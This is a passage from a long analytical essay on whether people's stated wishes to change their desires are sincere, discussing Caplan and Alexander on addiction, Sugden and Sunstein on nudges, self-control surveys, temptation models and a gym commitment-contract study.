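Incentives such as the boss's threat and the $20,000 commitment contract partly determine whether he drinks. But his goal in every row, including the three in which he drinks before he first succeeds, is to stay sober.

The arithmetic shows what the incentive test can measure. Let S be the strength of everything that favours staying sober, D the strength of everything that favours drinking, and r the strength of a reward for abstaining. He abstains when S + r > D, or

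r > D − S

In the first row, any reward stronger than 100 will keep him sober. A second man loves drinking and is glad that he does, but he also has a job he would like to keep, and for him too D is 200 and S is 100. He will stop for the same rewards. Both men buy less when the price goes up, both would take a clinic's money to stop, and both would put down the glass at gunpoint. An economist or value-learning system that observes only these responses can learn about D − S, but not whether the man would rather be without the desire that D measures.

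Caplan's evidence shows that abstaining was possible, and a listener who took "I can't stop" literally should change her mind. It gives no reason to think the wish was empty, because a man in a painful struggle and a man content with his preference would respond to a threat in the same way. Caplan's imaginary button for removing the craving would distinguish them better. The struggling man would have a reason to press it even if nobody was threatening him, while the contented man might press it only to save his job. People often make a small version of this choice. Alexander mentions that before writing his essay, he noticed an urge to go back to bed and took caffeine to get rid of it.

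To classify a desire as an urge, a listener must already believe the person who says it is unwelcome, and that statement is the one being tested. Alexander acknowledges that a gay man in a traditional religious community may not endorse his desires, and that a person of normal weight who wants to look like a supermodel may not endorse a normal appetite. Alexander doesn't want to call either a disease, but admits that he has only rough criteria for excluding them. The tolerant island discussed earlier would help in the gay man's case. The terms "goal" and "urge" describe the conflict well once we know a person has a substantive meta-preference, but they can't establish that he has one.

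### Is there a line between preference and constraint?

By 2023, Caplan had stated as a rule that no preference is a disease, because diseases are constraints. In June of that year, Alexander replied in *Sure, Whatever, Let's Try Another Contra Caplan On Mental Illness* that the distinction between preferences and constraints is incoherent. In one argument, he imagines a mediocre runner who normally gives up after 5 km. A demon threatens to kill the runner unless he runs another kilometre, and he manages it. After more threats he reaches 7 km and then, with a heroic effort, 7.1, but he collapses before 7.2. By the incentive test, he merely preferred not to run 7.1 km but was unable to run 7.2, although the difficulty was of the same kind throughout.

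In another example, the demon fits a dimmer switch to the nerves in Alexander's legs. At 25% he can shamble a short way in extreme pain if his life depends on it, and at 24% he can't. Caplan's rule seems to imply that he merely dislikes walking at 25% but is disabled at 24%. Alexander would say that the switch constrains him at both settings, and that at 24% no incentive could overcome the constraint.

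He also argues that most illnesses mix the two. A person with cancer who stays in bed could usually get up at gunpoint, while a person having a panic attack can't slow his heart on command. The economist Tyler Cowen argues in Marginal Revolution's *Scott Alexander and others on mental illness* (2020) that even if Caplan could describe schizophrenia as an unusual preference, it would not follow that schizophrenia is nothing more, since people with the diagnosis may also have poor working memory and trouble staying focused. Similarly, a drinker may both love alcohol and be unusually bad at resisting what he loves.

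Caplan had already said in 2020 that a person who does something either wanted to do it or had to, that these two categories cover every case, and that the grey areas are small. Gradual change alone doesn't refute him, since noon clearly differs from midnight even though day becomes night at no exact moment. But Alexander's examples do show that a choice between "wanted to" and "had to" leaves out how much pain and effort an action takes. As the demon turns down the switch, each step hurts more and takes more effort, until at 24% no amount of effort makes walking possible.

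Economists normally treat prices as constraints, because prices and income together fix the budget line. Caplan does this himself in his diagram of the effect of flu, where the sick person can still walk but each mile takes up more of her day. If extra minutes per mile count as a tighter constraint, extra misery per sober evening seems to count as one too. Caplan could answer that misery, unlike minutes, is a matter of taste. But Stigler and Becker would have looked for a difference in the cost of staying sober before assuming a difference in taste, and the drinker's behaviour fits both explanations.

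The drinker's sentence may therefore be a complaint about how hard it is to refuse. If he could turn down a drink without effort, he might be happy to go on liking whisky and have a glass at weddings. In that case he wanted control over his drinking, and a treatment that also removed the pleasure would take away something he values. If he would still want to lose his taste for whisky when refusing was easy and drinking did him no harm, the wish is a substantive meta-preference.

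Alexander also objects that the test fails by its own standard. Some depressed people shoot themselves rather than go on living with their illness, and some people with psychosis keep attacking police officers who are about to fire. Caplan can say that they preferred to die. Kevin Corcoran, a former student of Caplan's, concluded on Econlib in 2023 that a test is not very impressive if every result fits the theory. That is true of cases where the threat fails, but when a man puts down the glass at gunpoint, the test does show that he was not literally unable to do so.

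### Willpower as a budget

KevinDC, a reader of Caplan's 2019 Econlib post, tried to rebut its argument within consumer theory. He imagined a villain who threatens to torture Caplan's children unless Caplan runs a mile in eight minutes. Caplan might manage it, but no threat would get him to run six hundred miles at that pace, because stamina is limited. KevinDC argued that willpower is limited too, which would make it a budget like money or time. On this view, a drinker who can refuse one glass under pressure may still be unable to refuse every glass for the rest of his life.

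He supported this with research on ego depletion, the theory that acts of self-control use up a limited supply of mental energy. Another reader objected that this research has a mixed replication record. KevinDC accepted the point but thought it self-evident that nobody has infinite willpower. He is surely right, but we would still need to know whether a particular drinker had run out of willpower when he relapsed. Without reliable measurements of willpower, we can attribute any relapse to exhausted willpower as easily as to a preference for drinking.

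Sripada (2022), in *Mental Disorders Involve Limits on Control, Not Extreme Preferences*, gives a version of the argument that doesn't assume self-control draws on a supply of energy. Sripada, a philosopher and psychiatrist, describes the mind as having goals, spontaneous impulses, and a capacity to suppress those impulses. An impulse leads to action unless the person suppresses it. In many disorders the impulses come constantly for months or years, and at some point control fails. A person with obsessive compulsive disorder can resist any single urge to wash her hands, but resisting hundreds a day is unpleasant and leaves little attention for anything else. A person with ADHD suppresses most distractions, but a few get through and spoil her work. Sripada has applied the same reasoning to relapse in addiction.

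Suppose, for illustration, that a man has 20 urges to drink each day and resists each one with a probability of 99%, independently of the others. His chance of staying sober is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, for a day, 0.99¹⁴⁰, or about 24%, for a week, and about one in 400 for a month of 30 days. Holding a gun to his head could raise the 99% to nearly 100%, but only while the gun was there. The test would correctly show that he could have refused any given drink, but it would be almost no evidence of whether he could stay sober for months.

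In an article on Econlib, Corcoran describes the same gap as a hidden premise of the test, that a person can always do whatever he can do under a mortal threat. Even strong incentives can also take time to work. In a comment on the 2019 Econlib post, a reader who had worked in a psychiatric hospital described a depressed patient who wanted to go home. The doctor promised to approve it once they could have a conversation without the patient crying, and the patient took several days to manage fifteen minutes.

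Some evidence about longer periods supports Caplan. A reader of his newsletter, Bet On It, recalled the policy researcher Mark Kleiman's observation that treatment for doctors addicted to opiates relies on monitoring and swift penalties for a lapse. If that keeps them off drugs for years, long abstinence is possible too, given incentives that last as long. But Alexander's arithmetic predicts the same result, since monitoring adds to the incentive to stay sober every day. The example also doesn't show whether the doctors wanted to stop before they were monitored.

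### Why would anyone pay to lose a preference?

Sripada thinks the hardest thing for Caplan to explain is why people seek treatment. People with ADHD, depression or obsessive-compulsive disorder go to clinics month after month and put up with demanding therapies. If a depressed person most prefers to stay in bed, Sripada asks, why does she work so hard to lose that preference? And if she most prefers to lose it, why doesn't she get up? Sripada concludes that some constraint must be stopping her, and that Caplan's appeal to meta-preferences therefore relies on the constraints it was meant to replace.

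This dilemma overlooks the difference between going to the clinic and getting out of bed, which are separate acts with different burdens. Given how she feels this morning, the depressed person may prefer to stay in bed but also prefer a life in which she didn't feel that way. Pollak and Wales's distinction between conditional and unconditional preferences allows for both. Tom, for example, buys wine because he loves it, but could still pay for a course that taught him to love beer.

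In his 2020 reply, Caplan asked whether Alexander would react any differently to a patient who was tired of his "self-destructive preferences" and wanted help. The question is fair, because voluntary treatment can't establish that a patient was unable to act otherwise. But the example also undermines the claim that regret is mainly an excuse. A patient who goes through a year of unpleasant treatment with nobody pressing him has given good evidence that he wants to change, whether we call his trouble a preference or a constraint.

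The economist Arnold Kling raises a harder case in *Scott Alexander on human decision-making*. Someone wakes with a hangover and resolves never to get drunk again. Later, in company that encourages drinking, the desire for another drink is stronger than the resolution. Kling asks whether this person should seek treatment for the evening's preference, and says he sees no simple answer. In Alexander's terms, the resolution is the goal and the desire for a drink is the urge. But the drinker made the resolution when alcohol was least attractive and easy to refuse. Later, among friends, the same person might wish to worry less about drinking.

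## Do people also wish for the opposite?

Someone who heard only the morning resolution of Kling's drinker would think they knew what the drinker wanted. Arguments about public policy have often relied on such resolutions alone. In *Nudge* (2008), the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein propose a New Year's Resolution Test, which is a rhetorical question: how many people vow to smoke more, drink more martinis or eat more doughnuts next year? Hardly anyone does, and Thaler and Sunstein take this as evidence that people want to live more healthily than they do.

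They would help with nudges, which are ways of presenting options that make one choice more likely without forbidding the others. A cafeteria that puts the fruit before the cakes is nudging its customers. Thaler and Sunstein say that such policies should "make choosers better off, as judged by themselves".

The opposite-wish test checks whether people who state a wish also endorse its opposite. Its weakness is that people make resolutions about things they find hard, so the lack of vows to eat more doughnuts may only show that eating doughnuts is easy. A fairer opposite of "I will eat fewer doughnuts" is "I will stop feeling guilty about doughnuts", which is left out when we ask only whether anyone vows to eat more.

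### Jane and the cake

The economist Robert Sugden (2016) objects in *Do people really want to be nudged towards healthy lifestyles?* that *Nudge* uses "as judged by themselves" in two senses. The phrase can refer to what a person would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. It can also refer to a judgement she actually holds, at least when calm, and still acknowledges when she acts against it.

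The two meanings give different results for Bill, who has eaten a high-fat diet for years and believes he eats sensibly. A better-informed Bill might want a nudge towards salad, but the real Bill has never thought he needed one. Bill's own statements count only under the second meaning. Economists also dispute whether error-free preferences, like those of the better-informed Bill, exist at all.

Sugden then imagines a questionnaire for Jane, who is in good health but seriously overweight. She knows what dieticians advise but usually takes the cream cake anyway, and the questionnaire asks which statement best explains why. In one answer, she says she always goes into the cafeteria resolved not to have cake but can't resist when she sees it. In most of the others, she defends her choice. She might say that she loves rich food and has no wish to live to a great age, that she will eat better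 in a few years, or that all her grandparents were fat and lived long. Sugden thinks such answers often reflect a bias, such as trusting family experience over statistics. But Jane doesn't see them as errors, and he guesses that people would pick them more often than the answer about failing to resist.

Sugden also rewrites the confession. In the new version, Jane has resolved not to eat cake very often, but she has it when she is in the mood because she doesn't believe in being obsessive about her resolutions. An observer would see the same cake on her tray in both versions, but she feels differently about breaking the resolution. If she can't resist cake, she might be grateful to a cafeteria that moved it out of sight, just as Thaler's dinner guests thanked him for taking away a bowl of cashew nuts that was spoiling their appetites. Sugden accepts that the guests wanted this nudge. But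 if Jane thinks that resolutions should bend, she has much less reason to be grateful for one.

Either answer could be self-serving. "I can't resist" is an excuse, as Caplan said of drinkers, and "I'm not obsessive" is a flattering way to describe a lapse. Sugden admits that an observer might call the second answer a rationalisation, but he finds it coherent to value spontaneity. He argues that if Jane calmly endorses her habit of breaking resolutions, nobody can claim that eating the cake goes against her judgement. That seems right, though Jane may still be wrong about what is good for her. Someone who wants to nudge her for that reason should say so rather than claim to follow her judgement.

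### How many people admit to a problem?

Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, replies that many people do admit to weakness. One example is Joan, a student who would like to drink less but finds it difficult. She learns from a university campaign that four out of five students drink twice a month or less, cuts down, and is glad. Sunstein describes her as both a planner with second-order preferences and a doer with first-order preferences, and says the nudge strengthens the planner.

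To find out how common such cases are, Sunstein asked about 200 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, whether they had any issue of self-control. He began the question by saying that many people believe they have one, large or small, and mentioned eating, smoking, drinking and saving. 55% somewhat agreed that they did, 15% strongly agreed and 22% disagreed.

In a rejoinder, Sugden objects that this test is very easy to meet, because a single small lapse in any part of life would count. He adds that the question's opening words are a nudge, much like the campaign that persuaded Joan. Both criticisms are fair. The question also did not let people say that they had too much self-control, so it could not have identified anyone who wished for less.

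Sunstein also points to surveys in several countries in which large majorities approve of nudges towards healthy lifestyles. Sugden replies that people may approve because they think nudges are good for others, and accept being nudged themselves as a minor drawback. He would rather count how many people use tools for restraining themselves, such as the "panic button" that lets online gamblers lock their own accounts for a fixed period. According to a news report he cites, a British betting firm with 2.7 million online users was seeing about 3,000 locked accounts a week, or roughly one user in 900. This weekly figure may understate the demand, since the same rate over a year would mean 156,000 locks, or nearly 6% of users if nobody used the button twice.

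Sunstein concedes that some people would approve of whatever they were given. For example, Mary starts out in a cheap health plan and prefers it, but she would have preferred an expensive one if she had started in that. Her approval therefore can't be used to choose a plan for her, and Sunstein says that one must then ask directly about her welfare. Sugden doubts that such approval lasts. A patient who agrees to an operation because his doctor stressed the benefits may regret it on the way to the operating theatre, after reading a website that stresses the risks.

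### A survey with wishes on both sides

In *Taking the New Year's Resolution Test seriously*, Grubiak, Isoni, Sugden and colleagues (2021) asked people about wishes in both directions. They recruited 240 UK residents online, 150 of them women, with a median age of 31, and paid each £2 for a survey that usually took less than ten minutes. Participants read 32 statements in random order and rated how well they recognised themselves in each, from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely well"). The sample was not representative, and the researchers call the study exploratory.

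Half the statements favoured self-control and half favoured spontaneity, which meant leaving room to respond to situations as they arise. Eight were wishes for more self-control, such as "I wish I took more exercise", and eight for less, such as "I wish I felt less bad about lazing around". Another eight were about regret after eating a dessert or a healthy dish that turned out dull. The last eight were about what is important in life, such as resisting temptation or having occasional treats.

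Grubiak and colleagues conclude that people expressed judgements in favour of spontaneity about as often and as strongly as judgements in favour of self-control. When scoring the answers, they reversed the ratings of statements that favoured spontaneity, so that a high score always meant the person leaned towards self-control. A person who gave 6 to "I wish I felt less bad about lazing around" scored 2. To show how far their conclusion holds for wishes, the table gives their block scores and the average agreement before the reversal, which is calculated from their results for single statements.

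| Block | Score (7 = self-control) | Agreement with self-control statements | Agreement with spontaneity statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wishes for more self-control | 4.29 | 4.29 | none in block |
| Wishes for less self-control | 4.35 | none in block | 3.65 |
| Regrets | 3.88 | 3.49 | 3.74 |
| Importance in life | 3.77 | 4.39 | 4.85 |
| All 32 statements | 4.07 | 4.12 | 3.97 |

The two sides are close over all 32 statements, but the wishes are less balanced. People did wish for less self-control, but not as strongly as they wished for more. Wishes for more averaged 4.29 and wishes for less averaged 3.65. Reverse-scoring turns the 3.65 into 4.35, so the nearly equal scores of 4.29 and 4.35 mean that participants leaned slightly towards self-control in both blocks.

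The statements about life in general accounted for much of the difference. Participants agreed that it is important to make long-term plans and stick to them (4.90), and agreed more strongly that there is no harm in an occasional break from an exercise routine (5.39) and that occasional treats are an important source of happiness (5.87). These opinions don't conflict, because a person can keep to her plans on most days and take Sunday off without wishing for different preferences.

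Some of the wishes also measure something other than what a person would like to want. None of the eight wishes for more self-control is "I wish I liked exercise". They are about eating, drinking, exercising and sitting around, and Dana could agree with them because the gym is too far away. Among the opposite wishes, "I wish there was less social pressure to take exercise" is a complaint about other people's disapproval, not a wish to have different preferences. Someone who envies people who always eat what they like may just want to eat cake without gaining weight. The clearest higher-order wish in the list is "I wish I cared less about being in good shape", which averaged 3.59, a little below the midpoint.

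### Does the wish depend on what people have just been thinking about?

Before seeing the statements, half the participants described a memorable meal and why they had enjoyed it. The other half described something they had done for their health and why they had found it satisfying. If recalling these experiences changed their answers, a wish for more self-control might reflect only what the person had just been thinking about.

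The memories made little difference. The overall score was 4.06 after people recalled the meal and 4.08 after they recalled the healthy effort (p = 0.761). Wishes for more self-control scored 4.22 and 4.36, and the reversed score for wishes for less was 4.45 and 4.25. None of these differences was statistically significant. Only the difference in regrets came close to significance, at 3.80 and 3.95 (p = 0.084). Grubiak and colleagues chose these memory tasks because, in an earlier pilot with 241 people, the tasks had affected answers about regret and about importance in life. The test therefore had a reasonable chance of finding an effect.

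This is some evidence that these answers reflect more than a passing mood. But remembering a good meal is much milder than having one in front of you. Grubiak and colleagues say they studied only cool judgements, whereas Kling's drinker was not judging coolly in the morning or in the evening.

### Did the same people agree with both?

Very different answers can produce an average near the middle of the scale. Suppose someone gives 6 to every wish for more self-control and 6 to every wish for less. After the reversal, her average is 4. Someone who gives 2 to everything also averages 4, and so does a group in which half want only more self-control and half want only less. The opposite-wish test needs to tell these cases apart. Grubiak and colleagues do not report how many participants agreed with both sets of wishes, but their other figures give some indication.

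They report that, after the reversal, each statement in the two wish blocks correlated positively with the rest of the scale. Taken at face value, this means that people who wished for more self-control tended to reject wishes for less. But the spread of the scores points the other way. The standard deviation, which measures how much individuals differ, was 1.09, 1.30, 0.81 and 0.71 in the four blocks. If a person's scores in the four blocks were unrelated, the standard deviation of her overall average would be

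√(1.09² + 1.30² + 0.81² + 0.71²) / 4 ≈ 0.50

Positive relations between the blocks would make the figure larger. The reported figure is 0.42. So on balance, people who leaned towards self-control in one block leaned towards spontaneity in another, as would happen if many of them agreed with both sets of wishes. Some statistical software automatically reverses statements that correlate negatively with the others before calculating such correlations, which could explain the mismatch.

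The results for diet fit this reading. Participants rated how healthy their diet was compared with the average diet of people their age. For each extra point on that seven-point rating, agreement was about 0.26 lower with wishes for more self-control and about 0.22 lower with wishes for less, after allowing for age, gender, exercise and the memory task. So people who thought they ate badly tended to agree more with wishes to have more self-control and also with wishes to mind less. This makes sense, because either change would end the discomfort of falling short of their own standards. Knowing how many people had both wishes would require the individual answers.

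### What people do when a desire conflicts with a goal

Diary studies are a useful check on general wishes because they record what people did about particular desires. Wilhelm Hofmann and colleagues (2012) contacted 205 people seven times a day for a week and collected 7,827 reports of desires. According to Grubiak and colleagues' summary, 47% of the desires conflicted with a personal goal. People tried to resist 42% of all desires and acted on 17% of those they tried to resist.

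Delaney and Lades (2015), in *Present Bias and Everyday Self-Control Failures*, had 142 people reconstruct the previous day episode by episode. The participants reported 2,059 desires, of which 1,423 conflicted with a goal. They tried to resist 798 of these conflicting desires and gave in 286 times. They made no attempt to resist the other 625, or 44% of those in conflict. Grubiak and colleagues estimate that this share was perhaps 30% in Hofmann's study.

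An economist who counted every broken resolution as a failure of self-control would therefore include many cases in which the person wasn't trying to resist. Some of these people may have been like the flexible Jane, who was happy to let a goal wait. But not resisting doesn't prove that a person approved of giving in. The person may have given up after many failures, or acted before noticing the conflict. Some people also protect their goals without much resisting. *Beyond resistance* (Wenzel and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that people with high self-control report fewer conflicts between desires and goals, but are not necessarily better at resisting desires.

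In Hofmann's study, self-control failed most often with desires to use media and desires to work. Some people tried not to work and worked anyway. A New Year's Resolution Test that asked only about cigarettes and doughnuts would miss this failure of self-control, and nudging these people towards more discipline in their work would have made things worse.

In *Self-control failures, as judged by themselves*, Lades and Delaney (2024) answer Sugden with a larger sample of 248 people at a university, who reported 3,676 desires. They count a failure only when a person tried to resist a desire and then acted on it, which happened with 14% of the desires. The sample includes 145 people from the earlier study, so the two results are not independent. After adjusting for how many desires people had and acted on, good mood averaged 4.35 on a 0 to 6 scale in episodes without a failure, 3.90 in episodes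 with one and 3.54 in episodes with two or more. Lades and Delaney caution that a bad mood may have caused the failures rather than resulted from them.

This is better evidence than Sunstein's single question, because trying to resist takes effort and is aimed at a specific temptation. It shows that people regularly fail in ways they themselves acknowledge, so Sugden's guess that such failures are uncommon looks too strong. But it doesn't show that people want more self-control in general, since the same person may try to resist her phone at work and be happy to ignore her diet at dinner.

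### Asking people about nudges for themselves

Sugden objected that people answering the opinion polls might want nudges for everyone else, not themselves. *'Better off, as judged by themselves'* (Gold, Lin and colleagues, 2020) therefore asked 1,715 people in the United States and the United Kingdom whether nudges would be acceptable for changing their own behaviour. Participants rated the acceptability of real policies from 1 to 9, including signs about the health benefits of taking the stairs, smaller plates, graphic warnings on cigarette packets, and automatic enrolment in an investment scheme. Average ratings were 7.28 for exercise, 6.97 for diet, 6.55 for smoking, 6.53 for alcohol and 4.72 for finance.

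Participants who expected a nudge to work on them tended to find it more acceptable, partly because they also wanted to change their behaviour in that way. Gold and colleagues conclude that, in a sense, people accept these nudges because the nudges would make them better off by their own judgement.

The results answer part of Sugden's objection, but accepting a sign on the stairs is very different from wishing for it. Only about 14% of the participants smoked, so most of those who rated the cigarette warnings had no smoking habit to give up. The instructions also told everyone that the methods were designed to guide people to the best decision for their own health and wellbeing, an aim that is hard to disagree with.

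Every health nudge that Gold and colleagues tested encouraged more restraint. They could have added a menu that hides the calorie counts, or a poster in the stairwell telling people that it is fine to take the lift. If participants had found these about as acceptable, the high ratings would have shown that people tolerate nudges in general. If participants had rejected these opposite nudges, the claim that people want help with self-control would be much stronger.

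### What agreeing with both sides can show

Suppose Dana says "I wish I liked exercise" and, a few minutes later, is asked whether she also wishes she could enjoy an idle evening without guilt. In the earlier example, the first wish alone raised the chance that she thinks an active life is better from 30% to only about 33%. Suppose 20% of people who hold that view would agree with the opposite wish, compared with 70% of people who don't, and that within each group the two answers are unrelated. If Dana rejects the opposite wish, the chance that she holds the view rises to about 56%. If she agrees with it, the chance falls to about 12%.

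These numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on the 20%. People who think an active life is better may long for a guilt-free evening as much as anyone else. If 70% of them would also agree with the opposite wish, the listener learns nothing from Dana's second answer, and the chance stays at 33%. A researcher would need to know how people with a settled view answer both questions before treating agreement with both wishes as a sign that a wish is empty.

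Dana may also agree with most statements in a survey. Researchers can check this by including statements that nobody could sensibly accept together, such as "I wish I took more exercise" and "I already exercise as much as I would like". If she agrees with both, her answers are unreliable. But she could sensibly wish both to exercise more and to enjoy idle evenings, because she may want to run on two evenings a week and enjoy the other five in peace. Both wishes would then be informative, and treating them as cancelling each other out would lose that information.

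A question about trade-offs can help with the remaining cases. The listener asks Dana whether she would rather wake up tomorrow keen on exercise or at ease on the sofa. If she wants only to stop feeling torn, she may not mind which. If she is torn but thinks an active life is better, she should choose to be keen on exercise, perhaps with regret, and make the same choice when the listener reverses the options. The listener can then combine this question with the equal-price test by adding that Dana's health would be the same either way.

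Rejecting the opposite wish is not conclusive either. "I wish I cared less about being in good shape" sounds bad to many people, and the social approval that leads Dana to praise exercise may also lead her to reject this wish. A private survey reduces the pressure to give an approved answer, but she may have internalized that approval long ago.

Kling's drinker could answer the trade-off question twice, once hungover and once at the party. If he chose to lose the taste for drink both times, his friends would have good reason to believe his morning resolution. If he chose to lose the taste in the morning and the worry in the evening, he might be sincere both times, and his friends would still have to decide which answer to act on.

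## Does paying to limit one's own choices prove the wish?

While still hungover, Kling's drinker could back up his resolution by handing a friend $200 and telling the friend to keep it if he gets drunk that night. If he only wanted to sound sorry, he could do that for free. Economists call this a commitment contract, an agreement that limits a person's own later choices or penalises some of them, with no financial gain. Someone who expects to stay sober anyway gains nothing by signing, and someone who is happy to get drunk stands to lose $200. That leaves people who want to behave differently from how they expect to behave, so many economists have treated signing as much better evidence of such a wish than stating it.

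### What is a menu worth?

Someone who wishes she preferred salad has a similar reason to pay to have the burger taken off the menu. Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, describe a person who chooses in the morning which dishes will be available at lunch, when she will be hungry. In their model, every dish has two numbers. Its value, u, is what the dish is worth to her when nothing else is on offer. Its temptation, v, is the strength of her lunchtime urge to eat it. At lunch she eats the dish with the highest sum of the two, and a menu is worth

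highest (u + v) − highest v

If she eats the most tempting dish, its temptation appears in both terms and cancels out, leaving only the dish's value. If she eats another dish, she gets that dish's value minus the cost of self-control, which is the difference in temptation between the most tempting dish and the one she eats.

Suppose salad has a value of 5 and no temptation, and a burger has a value of 2.

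| Menu | Burger's temptation | What she eats | Worth of the menu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salad only | none on the menu | salad | 5 − 0 = 5 |
| Burger only | 4 | burger | 6 − 4 = 2 |
| Both | 4 | burger | 6 − 4 = 2 |
| Both | 2 | salad | 5 − 2 = 3 |

With both dishes on the menu and a temptation of 4, she eats the burger, so she would give up as much as 3 units to have it removed. With a temptation of 2, she eats the salad, but resisting the burger leaves her 2 units worse off, so she would give up as much as 2 units to have it removed. In this second case, an observer would see her choose salad whether or not the burger was available, and might conclude that the burger made no difference to her.

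Choices between menus can therefore reveal things that choices from a menu can't. Caplan's incentive test for drinkers could measure only how far the desire to drink outweighs everything against it. With menus, an observer can learn u from how a person ranks menus with a single dish, and v from how much her valuation of a menu changes as its most tempting dish changes. Gul and Pesendorfer prove that this works for anyone whose rankings meet four conditions, three of which are standard in economics. The fourth, called set betweenness, requires that if she likes menu A at least as much as menu B, she ranks the two combined no higher than A and no lower than B. This excludes a person who wants both dishes available because she doesn't know what she will feel like eating, and someone who finds a whole table of cakes harder to resist than the best cake alone.

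In an older approach, which began with Robert Strotz in 1955, the person plans one lunch in the morning but prefers another when lunchtime comes, a change called time inconsistency. Her morning self restricts the menu only if it expects her lunchtime self to choose the burger. Removing the burger then satisfies the morning self's preference and frustrates the lunchtime self's, as in the models that George criticised. In Gul and Pesendorfer's model, she is a single person with stable preferences, and removing the burger makes her better off. But they point out that the two models imply the same behaviour when the temptation is too strong to resist. Her payment alone therefore can't show whether removing the burger makes her better off overall or only satisfies the preference she had in the morning.

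### Removing the burger or losing the taste for it

Suppose she could take a pill that removed the burger's temptation. With both dishes on the menu, she would eat the salad without a struggle, and the menu would be worth 5, the same as a menu without the burger. In the model, she would pay as much for the pill as for the shorter menu.

People who pay to limit their choices might not want different preferences. A woman who looks forward to a burger every Saturday might pay for a weekday lunch menu without burgers but refuse a pill that would stop her liking them. Thaler's dinner guests were glad when he took the cashew nuts away, but nobody reported that they wanted to stop liking cashews. Some people also dislike having to choose, whatever is on the menu.

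Her payment to remove the burger doesn't rule out prices as the explanation either. The burger may have a value of only 2 because it is bad for her heart. If it were as healthy as the salad, its value might be 6. With a temptation of 4, the menu with both dishes would then be worth 10 − 4 = 6, against 5 for salad alone, and she would pay to keep the burger. Her willingness to pay to remove it would be sincere but would still fail the equal-price test.

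A wish to enjoy salad more is different, because taking away the burger makes her eat salad but may not make her enjoy it more.

### Gym members who signed up for more visits and for fewer

This reasoning assumes that people who pay to limit their choices understand what they are paying for. Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019), in *Who Chooses Commitment?*, tested that assumption with 1,248 members of a fitness centre in the American Midwest. Members answered questions online, and the researchers then recorded their visits for four weeks. Separate questions offered a choice between $80 for certain and $80 only if the member came at least 8, 12 or 16 times in those weeks. The conditional payment could never earn a member more than the certain one, so the only reason to prefer it was to put pressure on oneself. Even so, 64% of members chose it at 8 visits, 49% at 12 and 32% at 16.

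The researchers also offered contracts for fewer visits, such as one that paid $80 only if the member came 11 times or fewer. Between 27% and 34% of members took these, depending on the target. About half of the people who took a contract for more visits also took the contract for fewer visits at the same target. Nobody can go to the gym at least 12 times and at most 11 times in the same four weeks, whereas a person in the survey of opposite wishes could sensibly want both more discipline and less guilt.

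Carelessness doesn't seem to explain this. Only 3.5% of members failed an attention check, and 1.8% chose a plainly worse option. When Carrera and colleagues excluded these people and those who had twice failed a comprehension check, demand for the contracts for fewer visits fell only from 31% to 30%. Members also understood which contract was which. Those who expected to make many visits thought they were more likely to meet a contract for more visits and less likely to meet one for fewer. Members who forecast two or four visits above the limit were nearly as likely to take the contracts for fewer visits as those who expected to stay below it, so people didn't take these contracts only because they expected to meet them anyway.

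Carrera and colleagues used a separate measure to find out who wanted help with self-control. A reward of $1 per visit is worth about $8 to a member who expects to make about 8 visits. If they would give up more than $8 for it, they presumably value the extra push to go to the gym. At $1 a visit, members expected to come 12.92 times on average, but they valued the reward at $18.30. The researchers call the excess the behaviour change premium. A more cautious calculation leaves out this first dollar per visit, because some people may simply like being offered a reward. By that calculation, members valued each additional visit by their future selves at $1.78.

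So, on average, members did want to exercise more than they expected to. They also underestimated the problem, since they forecast 11.5 visits in four weeks without any reward and made 7.2.

But this measure hardly predicted who took the contracts. A member whose premium was one standard deviation higher was only about 3 percentage points more likely to take a contract for more visits. Members who overestimated their future attendance the most were more likely to take one, although they seemed less aware of their time inconsistency.

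The researchers also gave some members information about the problem. In the stronger version, members saw a graph of their past visits, estimated their weekly average from it, and read that earlier participants had overestimated their attendance by about one visit a week. These members made more realistic forecasts, and their premium rose by $1.36 per dollar of reward, from an average of $0.66 among members without the information. Yet fewer of them took the contracts for more visits, probably because they were less confident of reaching the target. Knowing that they skipped the gym gave them more need of a push, but also more reason to fear losing $80.

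### How noise can look like a wish

A commitment contract is hard to value. A member has to guess how often they would go without it, how much the $80 would motivate them, and how likely illness or work is to get in the way. Carrera and colleagues show what happens when people make these judgements with some error. Suppose that 5% of people want a contract, and that 10% of people choose the opposite of what they want. The share who sign is

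0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.14

In this example, people who want the contract and people who don't are equally likely to make a mistake, but nearly three times as many people sign it as want it. Because few people want the contract, far more can sign by mistake than can refuse by mistake. About two-thirds of those who sign don't want it.

True demand for commitment contracts is probably low. Someone who signs up for 12 visits will regret it if she catches flu. Carrera and colleagues consider a simple case with one possible visit, where the cost of going is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1 and exceeds the benefit at least one time in five. Under these assumptions, nobody who expects to give later benefits at least 80% of their proper weight should want a contract of any size. If many people sign anyway, some of them are probably making mistakes. They may also feel pressure to say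 yes, or assume that researchers wouldn't offer something worthless.

At every target, people who took one contract were more likely to take the other. Random errors would not produce this pattern if everyone were equally prone to them, but they can if some people make many more errors than others. Suppose there are 100 members, none of whom wants to be tied to a target. Sixty judge the contracts correctly and refuse both. The other 40 find them confusing and accept each one half the time. Then 20 sign up for more visits and 20 for fewer, including 10 who sign up for both. Half of those who sign up for more visits also sign up for fewer, compared with a fifth of all members.

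The example also shows why a researcher can't discard the people who took both contracts and trust the rest. Ten of the imaginary members took only the contract for more visits, and they had no more desire for a contract than anyone else. Carrera and colleagues found no sign that real members who made the same choice placed a higher value on being pushed.

Still, real members who had gone more often in the past, or who had higher goals, were more likely to take the contracts for more visits and less likely to take those for fewer, so their choices were not simply random. Carrera and colleagues do not claim that mistakes explain every decision to take a contract, and they note that larger stakes might lead people to choose more carefully. They also discuss an earlier study of data-entry workers by Kaur, Kremer and Mullainathan (2015), in which demand for contracts was related to time inconsistency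 only after the workers had gained experience with them.

Valuations in dollars are less vulnerable to error than yes-or-no answers. If one member overvalues a reward by $3 and another undervalues it by $3, the errors cancel in the average. But the average is weak evidence about any one person. A third of the individual estimates of the premium were negative, which would mean those members wanted to go to the gym less. Carrera and colleagues think most of these estimates were errors.

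### Did the contracts help the people who took them?

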